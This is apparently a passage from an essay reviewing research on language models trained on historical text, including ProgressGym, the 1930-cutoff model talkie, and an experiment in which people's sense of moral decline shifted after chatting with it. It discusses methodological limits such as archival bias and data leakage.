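The models simulate people in three tasks for an AI assistant. In the first, the assistant has to learn and *follow* the preferences of each century in turn. In the second, it has to *predict* the values of later centuries, and scores higher the closer it comes. In the third, the assistant and the simulated people *co-evolve*. The people also learn from the assistant's answers, and the score depends on how close the people come to later values.

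Qiu and colleagues tried two simple approaches. In the first, they retrained the assistant on each century's preferences as these became available. In the second, they projected the recent trend forward and trained the assistant on the projection. If the seventeenth-century model preferred answer A and the eighteenth-century model preferred B, a straight-line projection would give a strong preference for B in the nineteenth.

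| Task in *ProgressGym* | Full marks | Best score, current preferences | Best score, projected preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 8 | 7.03 | 6.95 |
| Predict | 45 | 31.68 | 31.33 |
| Co-evolve | 45 | 38.65 | 38.96 |

An approach that made no predictions scored best on the prediction task, but only by a small margin. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory, and some runs failed because repeated training had damaged the assistant's ability to follow instructions.

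The scores are hard to interpret because the historical models resemble one another. Their answers to questions about moral foundations, such as fairness and loyalty, were very similar across all nine centuries. Qiu and colleagues suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable. But the results would look the same if every model had kept Llama 3's modern outlook. In that case, an assistant could score well without learning anything about the past. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models have a limited ability to reflect historical trends, and they trained a second set to improve on the first.

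Another problem is that the prediction and co-evolution tasks reward closeness to whatever people believed later. Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as neutral because it does not assume in advance which direction is better, but under these tasks a society that went from tolerating a minority to persecuting it would count as having progressed. Butterfield criticised Whig historians for similarly reading the past as a path to the present. Since the series ends in the twenty-first century, an assistant scores highest by arriving at today's values, which Qiu and colleagues did not want to lock in.

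### A model that stops in 1930

Several later projects have trained models from scratch on old text alone. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present talkie, the largest such model they knew of in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) from English-language books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court cases. The text stops at the end of 1930 because works published up to then are out of copyright in the United States.

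Some later information still got into the training data. A smaller early version could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the 13-billion-parameter version has a little information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks can come from misdated documents or from modern editors' introductions to old books. An editor introducing a slaveholder's memoir is likely to include a modern opinion of him along with modern facts, so these leaks could affect a model's moral judgments too.

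The 1930 cutoff mostly holds, however. Levine and colleagues measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, as expected of a model with little knowledge of those decades.

Talkie is also much weaker than current chat models, as its low scores in *Chronologic* showed. One reason is poor transcription. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. A confused answer about morals may therefore come from bad transcription rather than from the moral views of 1930.

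Modern language models helped train the chat version. Its developers first trained it on question-and-answer pairs made from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Then Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its answers, and Claude Opus 4.6 held practice conversations with it. Levine and colleagues accept that this inevitably makes its behaviour somewhat anachronistic. Claude graded how well the answers followed instructions, but it might also have marked down answers whose opinions it judged objectionable.

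### Twelve questions for 1930

In September 2026, Yakura and colleagues compared Talkie's moral views with those of GPT-5.5. They began with about 420 questions from older surveys, many of them Gallup polls from 1935 to 1969. They added 44 from the General Social Survey, an American series whose relevant questions start in 1972, picking the question in each subject area on which answers had changed most.

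Each question had to make sense both to someone in 1930 and to someone today, and it had to ask for an evaluation. This ruled out questions of fact, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer, and questions about the person's own behaviour, such as whether they had been to church that week. Two of the researchers then rated the remaining questions for moral content. Forty-one were left after this step, and the researchers chose 12 of them, eight from Gallup and four from the General Social Survey.

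The 12 questions concern married women's paid work, contraception, the death penalty, smacking children, euthanasia, abortion, interracial marriage, sex before marriage, same-sex relations, women in high political office, police permits for guns, and whether an openly homosexual person should teach. The researchers turned each question into an unfinished sentence and collected 25 completions from each model. Of GPT-5.5's 300 completions, 94 were neutral, so the researchers had it choose between two verdicts. The two models' verdicts were then opposite on ten of the 12.

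Disagreement on ten out of 12 questions exaggerates how far apart the two models are in general. Yakura and colleagues wanted contested subjects, and selected some of the questions because opinion on them had changed. A list about theft, murder and broken promises would probably have produced much more agreement. GPT-5.5 would also have disagreed with Talkie less often if it had been allowed to abstain. Talkie took more than one position on euthanasia and on smacking children, so its "side" on each was only one of those positions.

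Some of Talkie's verdicts may not be moral ones either. It called interracial marriage "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". This is a prediction that the couple won't get on, which a person could make without thinking the marriage wrong. It still sounds like 1930, when people often expressed disapproval as concern for the couple, but scoring it simply as condemnation ignores the difference between expecting a marriage to fail and thinking it wrong.

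Yakura and colleagues also compared Talkie's verdicts with the oldest Gallup figures for the same questions. The direction matched on five of the eight. Tossing a coin for each question would produce at least five matches about 36 per cent of the time, so this is weak evidence that Talkie reflects the opinions of its period. If abortion is left out because Gallup had asked about a specific case, the direction matched on five of seven questions, and at least that many would match by chance 23 per cent of the time.

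Even a perfect match would be hard to interpret, because all the polls were taken after Talkie's text ends. Yakura and colleagues write that no survey from the 1930s covers these topics, but they date their questions on married women's work and contraception to 1936. Those two are fairly close to Talkie's cutoff, but the question on sex before marriage dates from 1969. If Talkie's answers differ from a 1960s poll, they may misrepresent opinion in 1930, or opinion may have changed before the poll.

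It is unclear how much modern influence these verdicts contain. Yakura and colleagues say in one place that the version of Talkie they used was instruction-tuned and in another that it was not. If it was the chat version, Claude had helped to train it.

### What people learned from talking to it

In the main experiment, Yakura and colleagues asked 240 adults in the United States and Britain to rate, from 1 to 7, how much people today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago valued being "kind, honest, nice, and good". They then assigned 121 participants to Talkie and 119 to GPT-5.5. The participants chatted with their model and tried to predict how it would complete four of the 12 sentences, with up to three attempts at each. After another chat, they gave the ratings again.

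At first, both groups thought people a century ago had valued goodness more than people do today, in line with the illusion of moral decline. After talking with Talkie, participants lowered their rating of people a century ago from 5.49 to 4.66, while the GPT-5.5 group lowered theirs only from 5.54 to 5.39. Ratings of people today barely changed in either group. Perceived decline shrank by 0.87 points with Talkie and 0.08 with GPT-5.5, a difference of 0.79 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15).

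The conversations clearly changed what participants thought of the past, but their new opinions weren't necessarily more accurate. Participants rated how much people at the time valued kindness and honesty after discussing race, sex and the position of women. Somebody in 1930 could have prized both traits and still disapproved of interracial marriage. Participants may have found the opinions in Talkie's replies unkind and concluded that people then cared less about kindness. If so, they used present standards to judge what people valued at the time.

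The experiment also doesn't show that the absence of hindsight caused the change. Participants knew they were talking to a historical model, and Talkie differs from GPT-5.5 in size, ability and style. Talkie's developers have also trained a modern model with the same design on text from the web, which would be a closer comparison. The researchers took the second set of ratings within minutes, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts.

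Participants who had talked with Talkie were more likely to say that the conversation had changed how they saw the past and present, but not significantly more likely to say that it had made them reconsider their own values. A few went further, and one wondered which of our beliefs would shock future generations.

### Old texts and the people who didn't write them

Varnum and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*, point out that psychologists can survey only the living. They propose that models trained on historical text could stand in for participants from past societies. Unlike an archive, a model can respond to new questions. A researcher could ask a model of eighteenth-century Virginia about the tailor and the forbidden wedding, even if no Virginian ever wrote about such a case.

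The main objection is that these models represent what people wrote, not what they thought. Yakura and colleagues raise this objection to their own work, describing Talkie as "a generative extension of what was written and preserved". A model trained on the newspapers of 1786, for example, would not reflect the hope for abolition that Washington expressed in a private letter that year. Other people wrote what their editors, customers or neighbours wanted to read.

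A model's repeated answers also shouldn't be counted as the answers of different people. If Talkie defends euthanasia in 10 of 25 completions, this might reflect how often writers defended it, but it doesn't mean that two-fifths of the public agreed. A preacher who published a sermon every week contributes far more to the training text than the hundreds of people who listened.

The gaps in the record are worst for the people whose views matter most to disputes about the standards of the time. Few enslaved Virginians left any writing. Libraries then kept some papers and threw others away, and later projects scanned some of what remained. Anything lost at one of these stages is also missing from the model. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues found a similar bias in how models represent living people. Models' answers on psychological tests most resemble those of people in Western,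 educated and rich societies, and the resemblance declines steeply as societies differ more from these. Researchers could detect this bias because they could test people in other countries, but they can't test enslaved Virginians.

Varnum told Scientific American that the problem was a real challenge, and suggested weighting a model's answers to correct for the bias or comparing them with other historical evidence. Weighting can help when a group left too little text, since a researcher can count each of its documents several times, but it can't help when a group left none. It would also make a handful of enslaved people who learned to write and found a publisher represent hundreds of thousands who didn't, and whose lives may have been very different.

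Yakura and colleagues suggest a stricter test on a smaller scale. A researcher could continue training a bounded model on one person's writings up to a certain date and compare its answers with what that person wrote later. For Washington, training might stop in 1785, and the test would include the letter of 1786. A model that predicted his private support for gradual abolition would have learned something his public conduct didn't reveal.

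Within these limits, a bounded model offers a comparison with little hindsight. If GPT-5.5 plays an American of 1930 and its answers express much more unease about segregation than Talkie's, the difference may come from GPT-5.5's training on later text. It may also come from poor scans in Talkie's training data or from Talkie's limited ability. A researcher could then look for similar unease in newspapers and letters from 1930. Its absence from Talkie's answers wouldn't prove that nobody felt it, particularly among Black Americans, whose writing makes up less of the surviving record than that of white Americans.

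### Recording change and representing it

Talkie has a single cutoff date, so it can't record moral change alone. Recording change takes a series, such as the word vectors for each decade or the models for each century in *ProgressGym*. Yakura and colleagues propose a series of models with cutoffs between 1900 and 2000. If the earlier models condemned married women's paid work and the later ones accepted it, the series would record the change and help to date it.

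The sources would have to stay comparable from one model to the next. If the later collections contained more newspapers and fewer sermons, the morals recorded in the models could appear to change even if people's views had not. One of the two collections Xie and colleagues used kept the balance between kinds of writing steady, but it was about two thousand times smaller than the other. With vectors from the smaller collection, their method told virtues from vices correctly 80 per cent of the time for the 1990s, compared with 90 per cent for the larger one.

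A researcher finds moral change by comparing answers from the models in such a series, so no single model has to represent the change. The model whose text stops in 1900, for example, contains nothing about the opinions of 1950. A successful series would therefore show that old texts contain evidence of moral change, but not that GPT-5.5 or any other present-day model has learned from that evidence. A present-day model has read text from many periods and might have worked out how opinion moved, or it might have learned today's views together with a stereotype of strict Victorians.

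The series could help show whether a chat model has learned how opinion changed or relies on a stereotype that earlier people were stricter. Participants in the Talkie experiment predicted the model's verdicts and reasons, and their best attempts averaged 4.27 out of 5. A researcher could give a chat model the same task for every model in the series. If it relied on the stereotype, it would predict that each earlier model was stricter than the next, even on questions where opinion had stayed the same or become stricter over time. If it had learned how opinion changed, it should get those questions right and predict when both the verdicts and the reasons changed. Even then, the chat model and the series would have learned from many of the same surviving books, so they could agree about what Virginians thought and both be wrong about what the enslaved thought.
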